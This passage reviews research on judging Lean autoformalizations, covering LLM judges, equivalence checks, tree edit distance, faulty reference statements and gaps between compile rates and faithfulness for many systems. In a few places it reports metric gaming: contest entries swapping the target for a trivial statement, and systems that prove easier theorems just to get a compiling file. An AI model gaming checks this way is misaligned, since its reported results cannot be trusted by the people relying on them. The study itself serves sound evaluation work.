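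Zhang and colleagues had human verdicts on every rejection only for their own agent, so for other systems they built a two-stage model review to determine how many rejections were real. Claude Opus 5.5 agents with access to Lean and the textbooks first classify each rejection as a translation error, a mistake by the judge, or the result of a defective source statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then checks the classification. If only one stage finds a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol decides after seeing both reviews.

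They tested this review on 69 rejections with human labels. It found 47 of the 57 translations that the majority of human reviewers considered unfaithful, missing about one in six. It also flagged 4 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful, and checking in Lean showed that two of those four contained real errors the majority had missed. When two human reviewers agreed, the model review matched them in 84–91% of cases, compared with 77–84% for the third human. This is reasonable evidence for using the review in place of a human panel, but a panel that disagrees this much is not a demanding standard. The first stage may be unnecessary, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone found 46 of the 57.

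The situation in the formula's last row also occurs in practice. GPT-5.2 graded translations by two models released after it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that compiled. The review classified only 4 of these (7%) as translation errors. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to defective statements and 7 to both. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own translations, but part of the evidence does not depend on any reviewer. In nine pairs of translations, GPT-5.2 accepted one and rejected the other, although Lean proved the two equivalent. The translations in one of these pairs were identical, yet GPT-5.2 graded them 10 and 2. In another case, GPT-5.2 rejected a statement for supposedly using the inverse of the intended permutation, but Lean confirmed that the permutation, a product of two swaps, was correct.

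Calling the judge five more times per output did not help much, as 37 of the 50 rejections that were not translation errors still stood. Supplying the relevant Mathlib definitions made no difference either. Of 16 previously rejected outputs that humans considered faithful, the judge accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions.

A judge that rejects a share *f* of faithful outputs and accepts a share *m* of unfaithful ones can still rank systems correctly. If *s* is the faithful share of a system's compiling outputs, the judge accepts a share *m* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*s*. With *f* = *m* = 10%, a system at 99% appears to be at 89%, and one at 70% appears to be at 66%, so the ranking is correct but the gap shrinks from 29 points to about 23. This holds only if *f* and *m* are the same for both systems, which may not be the case if the judge tends to reject unusual encodings.

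### Repeated tries and harder mathematics

Huang and colleagues measured how often their judges accept correct translations and how often they reject wrong ones, a rate called specificity. They took the correct translations from the references in existing datasets, and produced the wrong ones by having a language model add, remove or change conditions and conclusions in correct statements. Their evaluation judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 78.59% of the references from ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, and rejected 79.68% of the wrong versions.

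If a judge's specificity is near 80%, the chance that it rejects every wrong translation falls quickly as more are tried, as the earlier example of eight tries showed. The table below gives this chance for the published specificities, including one for miniF2F, a set of school and competition problems. Each value is the specificity raised to the power of the number of wrong translations tried.

| Wrong translations tried | Qwen on ProofNet | DeepSeek-V3 on ProofNet | Qwen on miniF2F |
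|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% | 92% |
| 2 | 63% | 87% | 85% |
| 4 | 40% | 77% | 72% |
| 8 | 16% | 59% | 52% |

The calculation treats the verdicts as independent. If a model writes the same wrong statement eight times, a judge that reliably recognizes the mistake will reject every copy, but a judge that consistently misses it will accept the first one.

Judges also lose accuracy on advanced material, although most tests of them use school or undergraduate problems. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, translate statements and definitions from graduate textbooks. They then labelled 200 compiling translations as aligned or misaligned with the source. This test set, MA-Align, is deliberately close to balanced between the two labels, so guessing would score around 50%.

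| Judge | Two older benchmarks | MA-Align, definitions | MA-Align, statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, 14 billion parameters | 81.7% and 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean, 32 billion parameters | 82.6% and 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 with a tuned prompt | 82.1% and 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

CriticLean is a model trained to criticize Lean translations. The smaller version does well on the older benchmarks but little better than guessing on graduate-level statements. GPT-5.2 had an advantage because its prompt contained examples from the same textbooks, but it is proprietary and expensive, so Patel and colleagues chose the larger CriticLean for their main measurements. If a judge is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful outputs, and half of a system's compiling outputs are faithful, then one in four of the outputs the judge accepts is unfaithful.

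### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted Lean translation exists, a program can try to prove that the candidate and the reference imply each other. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, developed a test of this kind called BEq. It works as follows:

1. Assume the reference by closing its proof with `sorry`.
2. Try to prove the candidate with `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the available hypotheses for a fact that finishes the proof.
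3. If that fails, have a language model write short proofs using only a small set of proof commands. At least one successful proof must use the reference.
4. Swap the two statements and repeat. The pair passes only if both directions succeed.

For example, two statements say that a finite group of even order has an element other than 1 that is its own inverse. One writes the hypothesis as `Even (card G)` and the other as `card G % 2 = 0`. The proof in one direction takes two lines:

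```lean
have hG : Even (card G) := by exact?   -- convert one hypothesis to the other
exact sQ hG                            -- apply the assumed statement, sQ
```

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on 200 compiling translations that experts had compared with references. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that the experts considered equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the method accepted.

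| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Type check alone | 35% | 100% |
| Majority vote of 16 answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 | 70.6% | 85.7% |
| Lean's built-in notion of equality | 100% | 11.4% |
| BEq | 100% | 72.9% |

All 200 outputs in the test compiled but only 70 were right (first row), so compiling was weak evidence of correct meaning. Lean's built-in equality is far too strict, since it treats *n* + 0 as equal to *n* but not 0 + *n* as equal to *n*. BEq made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 51 pairs.

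Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with fixed proof strategies that run on an ordinary processor. The resulting metric, BEq+, had 98.0% precision and 48.3% recall on ProofNetVerif. It misses about half of the correct translations but works well for comparing systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human-judged accuracy. The correlation for compile rate was only 0.655, so it is a poor substitute for accuracy when comparing different models.

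Zhang and colleagues used BEq as a cross-check, with 40 expert-confirmed outputs as references. It certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent, including all 46 pairs that used the same encoding but only 67 of the 137 that did not. The other 70 pairs remain undecided, because a failed proof search doesn't show that two statements differ.

A more serious problem is that logically equivalent statements can differ in meaning. If a prover can prove two theorems, it can also prove that each implies the other, because the proof of each can ignore the other. Yu and colleagues give the example of "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem, which are now provably equivalent in Lean. A vacuous translation can pass an equivalence check in the same way. If a model states that *n*² − *n* + 2 equals itself, and a prover can prove the reference theorem about great circles, it can prove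 the implication in both directions. A false translation, such as the one of Putnam A6, cannot pass this way, because no sound proof leads from a true reference to a false statement.

To prevent such shortcuts, BEq limits the proof commands and checks that the proof mentions the other statement by name, but a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Two tests used pairs built to expose this weakness. BEq+ accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs in the test by Li and colleagues, and 94–96% of unrelated but logically equivalent pairs in the test by Yu and colleagues. It has high precision on ProofNetVerif because the wrong statements there are ordinary model mistakes, which its simple strategies can seldom prove outright. Stronger provers make the problem worse. When Li and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, it proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent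 pairs under two of their four prompts.

Both teams propose stricter relations. Li and colleagues let a proof move from one statement to the other only by rearranging the logic, rewriting with equations or equivalences from the library, changing variables, or weakening. Their program checks the finished proof object for any other step. It accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, 330 of 407 equivalent ones. Yu and colleagues compare hypotheses and conclusions separately, and their program returns "inconclusive" when it can prove neither a match nor a mismatch. It accepted none of the misleading pairs, but the relation also excludes some harmless rewordings, such as rewriting *a* < *b* as *a* + 1 < *b* + 1.

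### Tree edit distance

Generalized tree edit distance (GTED) compares two Lean statements without using a proof. A program extracts a tree of operators and their types from each statement, measures how much editing would turn one tree into the other, and converts the result into a similarity between 0 and 1. Dai and colleagues counted a translation as faithful if it scored at least 0.5. They had Claude Opus 4.7 judge each translation against the reference and took its verdicts as correct, though no human expert checked them. Measured against those verdicts, GTED had 95.0% precision and 51.0% recall.

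GTED errs when two statements look different but mean the same thing. In one case, a function type was `A -> B` in the reference and `forall _ : A, B` in the translation. Lean treats these as the same type, but GTED gave them a similarity of 0.143 because their trees have different nodes.

This weakness can change a study's conclusion. For outputs from a single attempt, the faithfulness rate was 51.1% when scored by Opus and 44.1% when scored by GTED, a difference of 7 points. For methods that use the compiler's verdict, the difference was 26–37 points. With one of those methods, the rate rose to 70.4% when scored by Opus but stayed at 44.1% when scored by GTED. Dai and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the compiler. Models often rearranged variables, hypotheses or quantifiers until a statement compiled, and this restructuring accounted for 30–56% of the outputs that Opus accepted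 and GTED rejected.

### When the reference or the source is wrong

Comparing a translation with a reference assumes that the reference is right. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 (31.8%) of the 371 reference translations in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, and published a corrected set, ProofNet#. These mistakes may also have distorted earlier tests of judges. If the copy of ProofNet that Huang and colleagues used had the same mistakes, some of the rejections counted as errors by their judge were correct.

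Dai and colleagues found two more errors in the corrected set. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/*n* is never an integer. The reference reads:

```lean
theorem exercise_1_30 {n : ℕ} :
  ¬ ∃ a : ℤ, (∑ _i : Fin n, (1 : ℚ) / (n + 2)) = a
```

The fraction is the same in every term, so the sum is *n* copies of 1/(*n* + 2), or *n*/(*n* + 2). The reference theorem is also false, because for *n* = 0 the sum is 0, which is an integer. A model translated the exercise correctly, but Opus rightly marked the translation as different from the reference, so it was counted as a semantic-only failure. The other faulty reference expresses "*p* is a zero divisor" as "*p* divides 0", which holds for every *p*. These two exercises account for two of the 16 semantic-only failures in the run that gave a gap of 8.6 points. A wrong translation will also pass if it repeats the reference's mistake.

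When there are no references to score against, errors can also come from the source text. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written, undefined in part, or missing context. A translator can render a false statement literally or repair it, and GPT-5.2 graded these two approaches inconsistently. On three false statements, it gave GPT-6 Astra's literal translations a score of 10 and rejected Claude Opus 5.5's versions, which added the missing hypotheses. On a fourth, it rejected the literal translation and accepted the repair.

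## Comparisons of systems: how large the gap is

Zhang and colleagues applied their two-judge rule to eight systems that translated the same 227 statements from university textbooks. Of these, 97 come from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. Seven systems had one attempt per statement and no tools: two general models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro), three models that specialise in translating statements (Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer and StepFun-Formalizer) and two that specialise in writing proofs (Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover). The eighth system is the GPT-5.2 agent with its tools.

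The "real gap" in the table includes only translation errors, as judged by human reviewers for the agent and by the two-stage model review for the other seven. The compile rates are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Compile rate | Accepted | Gap (points) | Real gap (points) | Real share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 78% |
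| StepFun-Formalizer* | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| Kimina-Prover* | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 100% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 88% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 97% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer* | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 81% |

*On 217 of the statements.

Every system has a gap. The agent's is the largest at 29.5 points, twice Goedel-Prover's, even though the judges rejected only 34% of the agent's compiling outputs, compared with 70% of Goedel-Prover's. The agent's gap is larger because many more of its outputs compile. The judges rejected 17% of the compiling outputs from GPT-5.2 without tools. At that rate, the agent's gap would have been 14.5 points, so about half of its gap comes from compiling more often and the rest from having a smaller share of those outputs accepted.

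Most of the rejections are deserved. Of the 145 among the seven systems without tools, the model review attributed 132 to translation errors, 7 to mistakes by the judges and 6 to defective source statements. Many of the errors are crude, such as tautologies, `True` placeholders and hypotheses that can never hold. Gemini-2.5-Pro is the exception, but it had only three rejections. The two proof-writing models often ignored the instruction to write only a statement and returned a proof, a malformed declaration or nothing usable.

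The agent's gap of 23.8 points counts only the 54 of 67 rejections that human reviewers confirmed. The gap varies by subject, from 21 points in complex analysis to 35 in real analysis, though the complex analysis figure is based on only four rejected outputs.

The gap also depends on the underlying model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5.2, the agent's gap was 26.9 points, and with Gemini-2.5-Pro it was 11.0. The judges accepted 64.8% of the Gemini agent's outputs, the highest rate of the three, but ranking the three by compile rate would have put that agent last.

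### A confirmed error: the matrix group

One of the agent's 54 confirmed errors is the earlier example about matrices. The exercise takes a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and asks for a proof that *G* contains the identity matrix. With simplified names, the agent's translation amounts to this:

```lean
theorem one_mem_G {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
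  (hne  : G.Nonempty)
  (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)     -- products stay in G
  (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G)                -- inverses stay in G
  : (1 : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) ∈ G := by sorry
```

It looks like a word-for-word rendering of the exercise. The usual proof is to take any matrix *A* in *G*, whose inverse *A*⁻¹ is also in *G*, and multiply the two to get the identity. The last step requires *A* to be invertible. Readers assume this even though it isn't explicit in the exercise, because "closed under inverses" makes no sense for a matrix that has no inverse.

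In Lean it does make sense, because a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. For singular matrices, which have no inverse, Mathlib's function returns the zero matrix. Now let *G* contain only the zero matrix and let *n* be at least 1:

- *G* is not empty.
- The only product is 0 × 0 = 0, which is in *G*.
- The only inverse is 0⁻¹ = 0, by Mathlib's definition, which is also in *G*.
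- The identity matrix is not 0, so it is not in *G*.

All three hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails, so the theorem is false. The set of all singular matrices is another counterexample, since a product of singular matrices is singular and Mathlib's inverse of each one is 0. Adding the hypothesis that every member of *G* is invertible repairs the statement, and the usual proof then works.

The error is easy to overlook. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

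### Two newer models

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, again with one attempt and no tools. Gemini-2.5-Pro was no longer available as a judge, so GPT-5.2 graded these outputs alone. For the eight earlier systems, dropping Gemini's grades changes the verdict on at most three statements per system. The table includes GPT-5.2's own one-shot translations, also graded by GPT-5.2 alone.

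| Model | Compile rate | Accepted | Gap (points) | Rejected outputs | Translation errors among them | Real gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 20.7% | 3.1 | 7 | 5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | 11.0 | 25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 | 29 | 3 | 1.3 |

The measured gap rose even though the review found fewer errors. Both newer models compile more often than the agent does with its tools, and the review found translation errors in only 4 of their 54 rejected outputs. Counting only the rejections that the review blamed on the judge alone, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 8% of each newer model's faithful outputs. The estimated rate was similar for the agent but only 2% (1 of 47) for Aristotle. At an 8% rate, a translator whose outputs compiled 95% of the time, and were always faithful when they did, would still show a gap of 7 or 8 points.

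Claude Opus 5.5 made the clearest of the four errors when translating a statement that counts the groups of order *n* up to isomorphism. The count should equal a product of partition numbers, which is the formula for commutative groups. For *n* = 4 it gives 2, since such a group is either cyclic or a product of two groups of order 2. The translation ranges over all the ways to define a multiplication on a set of *n* elements, but when it compares two of them, Lean silently uses the set's standard multiplication for both. Every group then counts as isomorphic to every other, and the translation reduces to the claim that the product of partition numbers is always 1.

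The last column does not give the models' error rates, because nobody reviewed the 189 outputs per model that GPT-5.2 accepted. When a human expert checked a sample of the agent's accepted outputs, 3 of 70 were wrong. At that rate, each model would have about eight more errors, which is more than the review found among all the rejections.

The review could be too lenient. It missed about one error in six when tested against human labels, though allowing for that barely changes the totals. Counting every output that either stage of the review flagged gives four errors for each model, or 1.8 points. A bigger worry is whether the reviewers were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage and so reviewed its own translations, and the second-stage reviewer, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra. The first stage also included the other model's translation whenever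 GPT-5.2 had accepted it, but the test against human labels did not. Lean proofs support the review's decision on 15 of the 50 rejected outputs that it cleared, either by showing that the output is equivalent to an accepted one or by refuting the judge's stated reason. The other 35 decisions rest on the two reviewers' judgment.

The textbooks are also public on GitHub, so both models may have seen the statements in training. The books contain no Lean code, so the models would not have found translations there, but familiar statements may still be easier to translate. Most of the mathematics is at undergraduate level. These results are good evidence that the gap for such statements is now small and that GPT-5.2 can no longer measure it well, but they provide little evidence about harder material.

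### Graduate textbooks

Patel and colleagues built MathAtlas from 103 graduate textbooks. It contains about 52,000 items, including definitions, which most other benchmarks leave out. Definitions matter because a system that can translate only theorems fails when a theorem mentions a concept that Mathlib lacks. On average, an item in MathAtlas depends on a chain of 30 earlier concepts.

The table shows selected results, judged by the larger CriticLean model. The gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight models, received a detailed prompt with graduate-level examples. The hardest subset consists of about 700 definitions and statements with the longest chains, mostly from fields such as algebraic geometry and Lie theory.

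| Task and model | Compile rate | Faithfulness rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% | 16.7% | 11.8 |
| Definitions, gpt-oss-20b | 20.8% | 11.7% | 9.1 |
| Statements, ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% | 9.2 |
| Statements, gpt-oss-120b | 21.7% | 7.8% | 13.9 |
| Statements, Goedel-Formalizer 32B | 23.2% | 7.1% | 16.1 |
| Statements, Kimina-Autoformalizer 7B | 27.3% | 2.3% | 25.0 |
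| Hardest subset, gpt-oss-120b | 14.6% | 2.6% | 12.0 |

Kimina-Autoformalizer's statements compile most often but are almost never right. ReForm's statements compile less often than those of four of the other five specialised models in the study, but ReForm has the highest faithfulness rate.

Better prompting helped more with definitions than with statements. When the detailed prompt replaced a bare one, gpt-oss-120b's compile rate on definitions rose by 15 points and its faithfulness rate by 10. On statements, the compile rate rose by 7 points but the faithfulness rate by only 1, so nearly all of the additional outputs that compiled were unfaithful.

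Models did better on definitions that Mathlib already contains, getting 27.9% of them right compared with 16.8% of the others. These two figures cannot average to the 16.7% in the table. They fit better with the 20.3% that Patel and colleagues give elsewhere as their best result on definitions, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

The judge was right on only 75% of statements in its own test. Its mistakes can't be spread evenly, because if it accepted a quarter of all wrong translations, it would have accepted at least about a quarter of Kimina-Autoformalizer's compiling outputs, and it accepted only 8%. It probably recognises crude errors much better than subtle ones. A more serious limit is that the study covers only open models of up to 120 billion parameters, so its results can't be used to predict how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do on the same books.

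### Longer statements

The gaps are much larger on *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) than on MathAtlas. The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. A system has to supply both the statement and a complete proof, so a file compiles only if the proof is valid too. Many of the theorems have several conclusions, and a typical reference solution needs four or five auxiliary definitions or lemmas.

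To score meaning, they break each intended theorem *T* into smaller theorems *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, called shadows, which together are equivalent to *T*. If *T* says that *A* implies both *B*₁ and *B*₂, the shadows are "*A* implies *B*₁" and "*A* implies *B*₂". A candidate passes if Lean can derive every shadow from it (the forward check) and can derive it from all the shadows together (the backward check). An unrelated theorem could in principle pass, as with other equivalence proofs, but the checks are mostly short proofs written in advance, which would fail for an unrelated theorem.

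| System, with the Numina-Lean-Agent tools | Compile rate | Passes all checks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 11.2% | 50.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 55.6% | 10.1% | 45.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 9.0% | 38.2 |

The strictness of the metric does not explain these gaps. Two mathematicians read all the compiling outputs from six configurations, excluding Opus 4.8, and judged only 17.8% faithful. The shadow checks rejected just three of the outputs that the mathematicians accepted, and accepted none that they rejected.

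Of the 110 compiling outputs from Opus 4.8, 20 passed in both directions. Another 20 passed only the backward check, so they were weaker than the intended theorem, for instance because they left out a conclusion or added an assumption. Five passed only the forward check and were therefore stronger. The remaining 65 passed in neither direction. The need for a proof may explain some of these mismatches, because a system that cannot prove the intended theorem can still produce a compiling file by proving something easier.

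Compile rate can be a decent guide to quality, but not when some submissions have no merit beyond compiling. In a public contest based on an early version of the benchmark, the 27 participating teams had an average compile rate of 61.6% but an average score of only 11.1%, even with partial credit for passing some of the checks. Many low-scoring entries had replaced the target with a trivial statement. None of the five teams with the highest compile rates was among the five with the highest scores. Among the six configurations that the mathematicians reviewed, however, compile rate ranked the systems almost exactly as the mathematicians did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

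Han and colleagues also applied their method to ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, after removing problems with faulty references. The gap averaged only 2.1 points across 16 models and never exceeded 7.8. ProofNet's reference statements are shorter, usually have one conclusion and need no auxiliary definitions. Most of the 16 models compiled almost nothing on the harder set, so the results don't cleanly compare the same systems, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that difficulty matters a great deal.

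### Specialised and general models

In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested specialised and general models on six benchmarks, from school competitions to advanced algebra. Each model had eight attempts per problem. A problem counts as compiled if any attempt compiles, and as faithful if the judge model, gpt-oss-120b, accepts any compiling attempt. The rates below are averages over the six benchmarks, except in the last column, which is for CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.

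| Model | Compile rate | Faithfulness rate | Gap (points) | Gap on CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer 7B | 73.2% | 34.4% | 38.8 | 79 |
| ReForm 32B | 81.6% | 68.4% | 13.2 | 38 |
| MathForm 8B | 88.1% | 72.4% | 15.7 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.3% | 76.5% | 1.8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 86.3% | 83.4% | 2.9 | 5 |

The last two are large general models, and when their output compiles, it is nearly always right. MathForm has a higher compile rate than Qwen3.7-Plus, but its faithfulness is 11 points lower. *Lean-GAP* found a similar reversal on graduate algebra. A specialised 32-billion-parameter Goedel model passed the automatic checks most often among single-attempt models, but it scored lower on average for meaning than GPT-5 and produced more unfaithful outputs.

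The specialised models have learned to write Lean that compiles. The compiled statements usually have the right meaning on familiar competition problems, but often don't on combinatorics problems. A plausible but untested explanation is that combinatorics problems tend to describe a game or an arrangement in words, and the translator has to model it from scratch, which gives it more chances to misread the problem and still write something well-typed.

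### Why gaps from different papers are not comparable

Three of these studies tested Kimina-Autoformalizer, so its results show how much the gap depends on the test. FormalMATH-Lite consists mainly of competition problems, and FATE-X covers advanced algebra. The last column is the faithfulness rate divided by the compile rate.

| Test | Compile rate | Faithfulness rate | Gap (points) | Faithful share |
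|---|---|---|---|---|
| University textbooks (Zhang and colleagues) | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 37% |
| Graduate textbooks (Patel and colleagues) | 27.3% | 2.3% | 25.0 | 8% |
| FormalMATH-Lite (Pu and colleagues) | 99.3% | 76.2% | 23.1 | 77% |
| FATE-X (Pu and colleagues) | 28% | 5% | 23 | 18% |
| CombiBench (Pu and colleagues) | 95% | 16% | 79 | 17% |

Four of the five gaps lie between 21 and 25 points, although the faithful share runs from 8% to 77%. On FATE-X, the model's translations rarely compile, so the gap can't exceed 28 points however low the faithful share is. On CombiBench, the faithful share is almost the same, but the model's translations compile for 95% of the problems, and the gap is more than three times as large. Because a higher compile rate leaves more room for a gap, a system's gap will usually grow as it goes from compiling nothing to compiling most problems, even if its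 translations are getting better.

Changing the threshold also changes the gap, even when the outputs stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues varied the minimum grade required from both judges between 7 and 10, the agent's gap ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 points. The choice of statements changes the gap too. Removing the 18 defective statements reduced GPT-6 Astra's gap from 11.0 to 7.2 points and the agent's from 29.5 to 27.8.

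The gap can grow or shrink with more attempts. For MathForm, Pu and colleagues also had two experts assess one randomly chosen attempt per problem on two algebra sets. On the easier set, the gap was 10 points for one attempt and 2 for the best of eight. On the harder set, it was 12 points for one attempt and 19 for the best of eight. However, experts assessed the single attempts and a model assessed the eight, so the effect of the number of attempts alone is unknown.

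Many competition problems ask a question, but a Lean theorem has to make a claim, so studies that use these problems must also decide which translations count as faithful. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that 98.7% of the 300 problems in their sample of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, are questions. A translator can write its own answer into the theorem, which makes the theorem false if the answer is wrong, or it can claim only that an answer exists, which may be trivial. For "find all *x* with property *P*", the claim that there is a set containing exactly those *x* is true whatever *P* is. Models that translated in a single step supplied an answer in 70.9% of cases. On a benchmark made up almost entirely of questions, whether the rubric counts such outputs as faithful could affect the scores more than any difference between the models.

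## Experiments at run time: what models do when the compiler rejects them

The GPT-5.2 agent, which had the largest gap of the eight systems, was also the only one that could compile a draft, read the error messages and try again. To measure what each of its tools contributes, Zhang and colleagues ran it on the 227 textbook statements with all eight combinations of three tools:

- Feedback: the agent compiles its current file and reads Lean's error messages.
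- Search: the agent looks up the type and definition of a Mathlib name, asks for names similar to one it has guessed, or searches the web.
- Drafts: the agent requests a first translation from Herald, one of the specialised models in the comparison.

The task and the rules for writing Lean are the same in all eight versions. In the version with no tools, GPT-5.2 translates in one attempt. In the table, "faithful" means the output compiles and both judges accept it.

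| Tools | Compile | Faithful | Compile but rejected | Rejected share of compiling outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 | 17% |
| Drafts | 65 | 56 | 9 | 14% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 | 27% |
| Drafts and search | 121 | 84 | 37 | 31% |
| Feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | 37% |
| Feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 | 30% |
| Feedback and drafts | 207 | 122 | 85 | 41% |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 | 34% |

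### What feedback and search add

Feedback has by far the largest effect. On its own, it raises the number of compiling outputs from 54 to 203 and the number of faithful ones from 45 to 127, but the number of compiling outputs that the judges reject also rises, from 9 to 76. Averaged over the four pairs of versions that differ only in feedback, the compile rate rises by 49.3 percentage points and the faithfulness rate by 27.2. The gap between the two rates therefore grows by 22.1 points, which means the judges reject about 45% of the additional compiling outputs.

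Feedback is still worth using to get faithful statements, since it nearly doubles their number. But it also makes compiling weaker evidence that a statement has the right meaning. The share of compiling outputs that are faithful falls from 83% without tools to 63% with feedback alone.

The effect varies by subject. In complex analysis, feedback raises the compile rate by 64.5 points and faithfulness by 47.4, though there are only 19 statements. In algebra, with 97 statements, it raises the compile rate by 45.4 points and faithfulness by 21.4.

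The agent's stopping rule may make the gap larger than necessary. A run ends the first time the file compiles, so the agent cannot reconsider a statement that Lean has accepted. The prompt includes an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but nothing enforces it.

Search helps most when the agent has no feedback, raising faithfulness by 13.9 points, probably because the agent can look up names it would otherwise have to guess. When the agent already has feedback, search adds only 3.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 7.7, so the true effect could be zero. With feedback, search also lowers the compile rate by 5.1 points and the gap by 8.1, so fewer outputs compile but a larger share of those that do are faithful.

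In one published run, on a statement about polynomials, the agent used the compiler and search together. After its first draft failed to compile, it looked up two guessed names for "constant polynomial", then turned to Mathlib's degree function and rewrote the condition as "the degree is not 0". With search available, the agent compiled its files about 30% less often. Fewer rounds of trial and error may give it fewer chances to drift from the source, which could explain the smaller gap, but the experiment does not test this.

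Herald's drafts are the least useful of the three tools. They raise the compile rate by 4.0 points and faithfulness by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error.

Adding a tool can change the results for many statements while barely changing the average. When the agent with feedback also gets search, it gains faithful translations of 30 statements and loses them for 25, though some of this must be ordinary variation between runs. Of the 227 statements, 175 (77%) are translated faithfully by at least one of the eight versions, compared with 58% for the best single version. The version with all three tools fails on 44 statements that another version gets right, and for 34 of these the compiler could not identify the right translation because the wrong one also compiles.

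### Longer runs are less faithful

For the four versions with feedback, Zhang and colleagues also grouped the runs by number of steps. A step is one use of a tool, such as writing the file or compiling it, and a run can have at most 24.

| Steps | Runs | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 199 | 82.9% |
| 3–5 | 199 | 68.3% |
| 6–9 | 180 | 62.8% |
| 10–12 | 92 | 50.0% |
| 13–18 | 81 | 42.0% |
| 19–24 | 157 | 11.5% |

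The percentage of faithful runs in the last row is low partly because it includes runs that never compiled. Of the 908 runs, 111 never compiled, and under the stopping rule nearly all of those must have continued to the limit. If all 111 are in the last group, then 46 runs in that group did compile, and 18 of those (39%) were faithful, which is still less than half the rate of the shortest runs.

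Difficult statements take more steps and are also easier to misread, so the decline does not prove that repeated repair damages the meaning. Of the 45 statements that GPT-5.2 translated faithfully without tools, only 8 stopped being faithful when the model got feedback. Whatever the cause, run length is a useful warning sign, and a reviewer with time to check only some of the compiling outputs should start with those from the longest runs.

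### Retries on ProofNet#

The judges in this experiment give no credit to text that fails to compile, so the results cannot show whether a rejected draft had the right meaning before the agent repaired it. Dai and colleagues did ask their judge about such drafts. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate the 186 problems of ProofNet#, first in one attempt and then with three methods that use the compiler. Each method allows about four calls to the model:

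- Retry: if the output does not compile, the model sees the errors and tries again, up to three times.
- Filter: the model writes four candidates without seeing any errors, and the first that compiles counts.
- Structured retry: the model lists the variables, hypotheses and conclusion in a fixed format, and a short program turns the list into Lean. After an error, the model revises the list.

| Method | Success | Semantic-only failure | Type-only failure | Both |
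|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| Retry | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |
| Filter | 131 | 11 | 37 | 7 |
| Structured retry | 129 | 11 | 39 | 7 |

The three methods give almost the same results, and each turns 23 of the 61 type-only failures into successes. Since filtering works as well as retrying, the error messages seem to add little here beyond the chance to try again. Most of the gain in structured retry's compile rate comes from the first revision, which raises it from 50.5% to 72.0%. After three revisions it reaches 75.3%.

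Sixteen type-only failures remain under all four methods, typically because the model has invented a plausible name. In one exercise about solvable groups, the model wrote `Solvable` instead of Mathlib's `IsSolvable`. Lean reported an unknown identifier but did not give the right name, and in three retries the model changed only the notation around the wrong one. Looking up the name would have solved the problem, which is consistent with the large effect search had on GPT-5.2 when it had no feedback.

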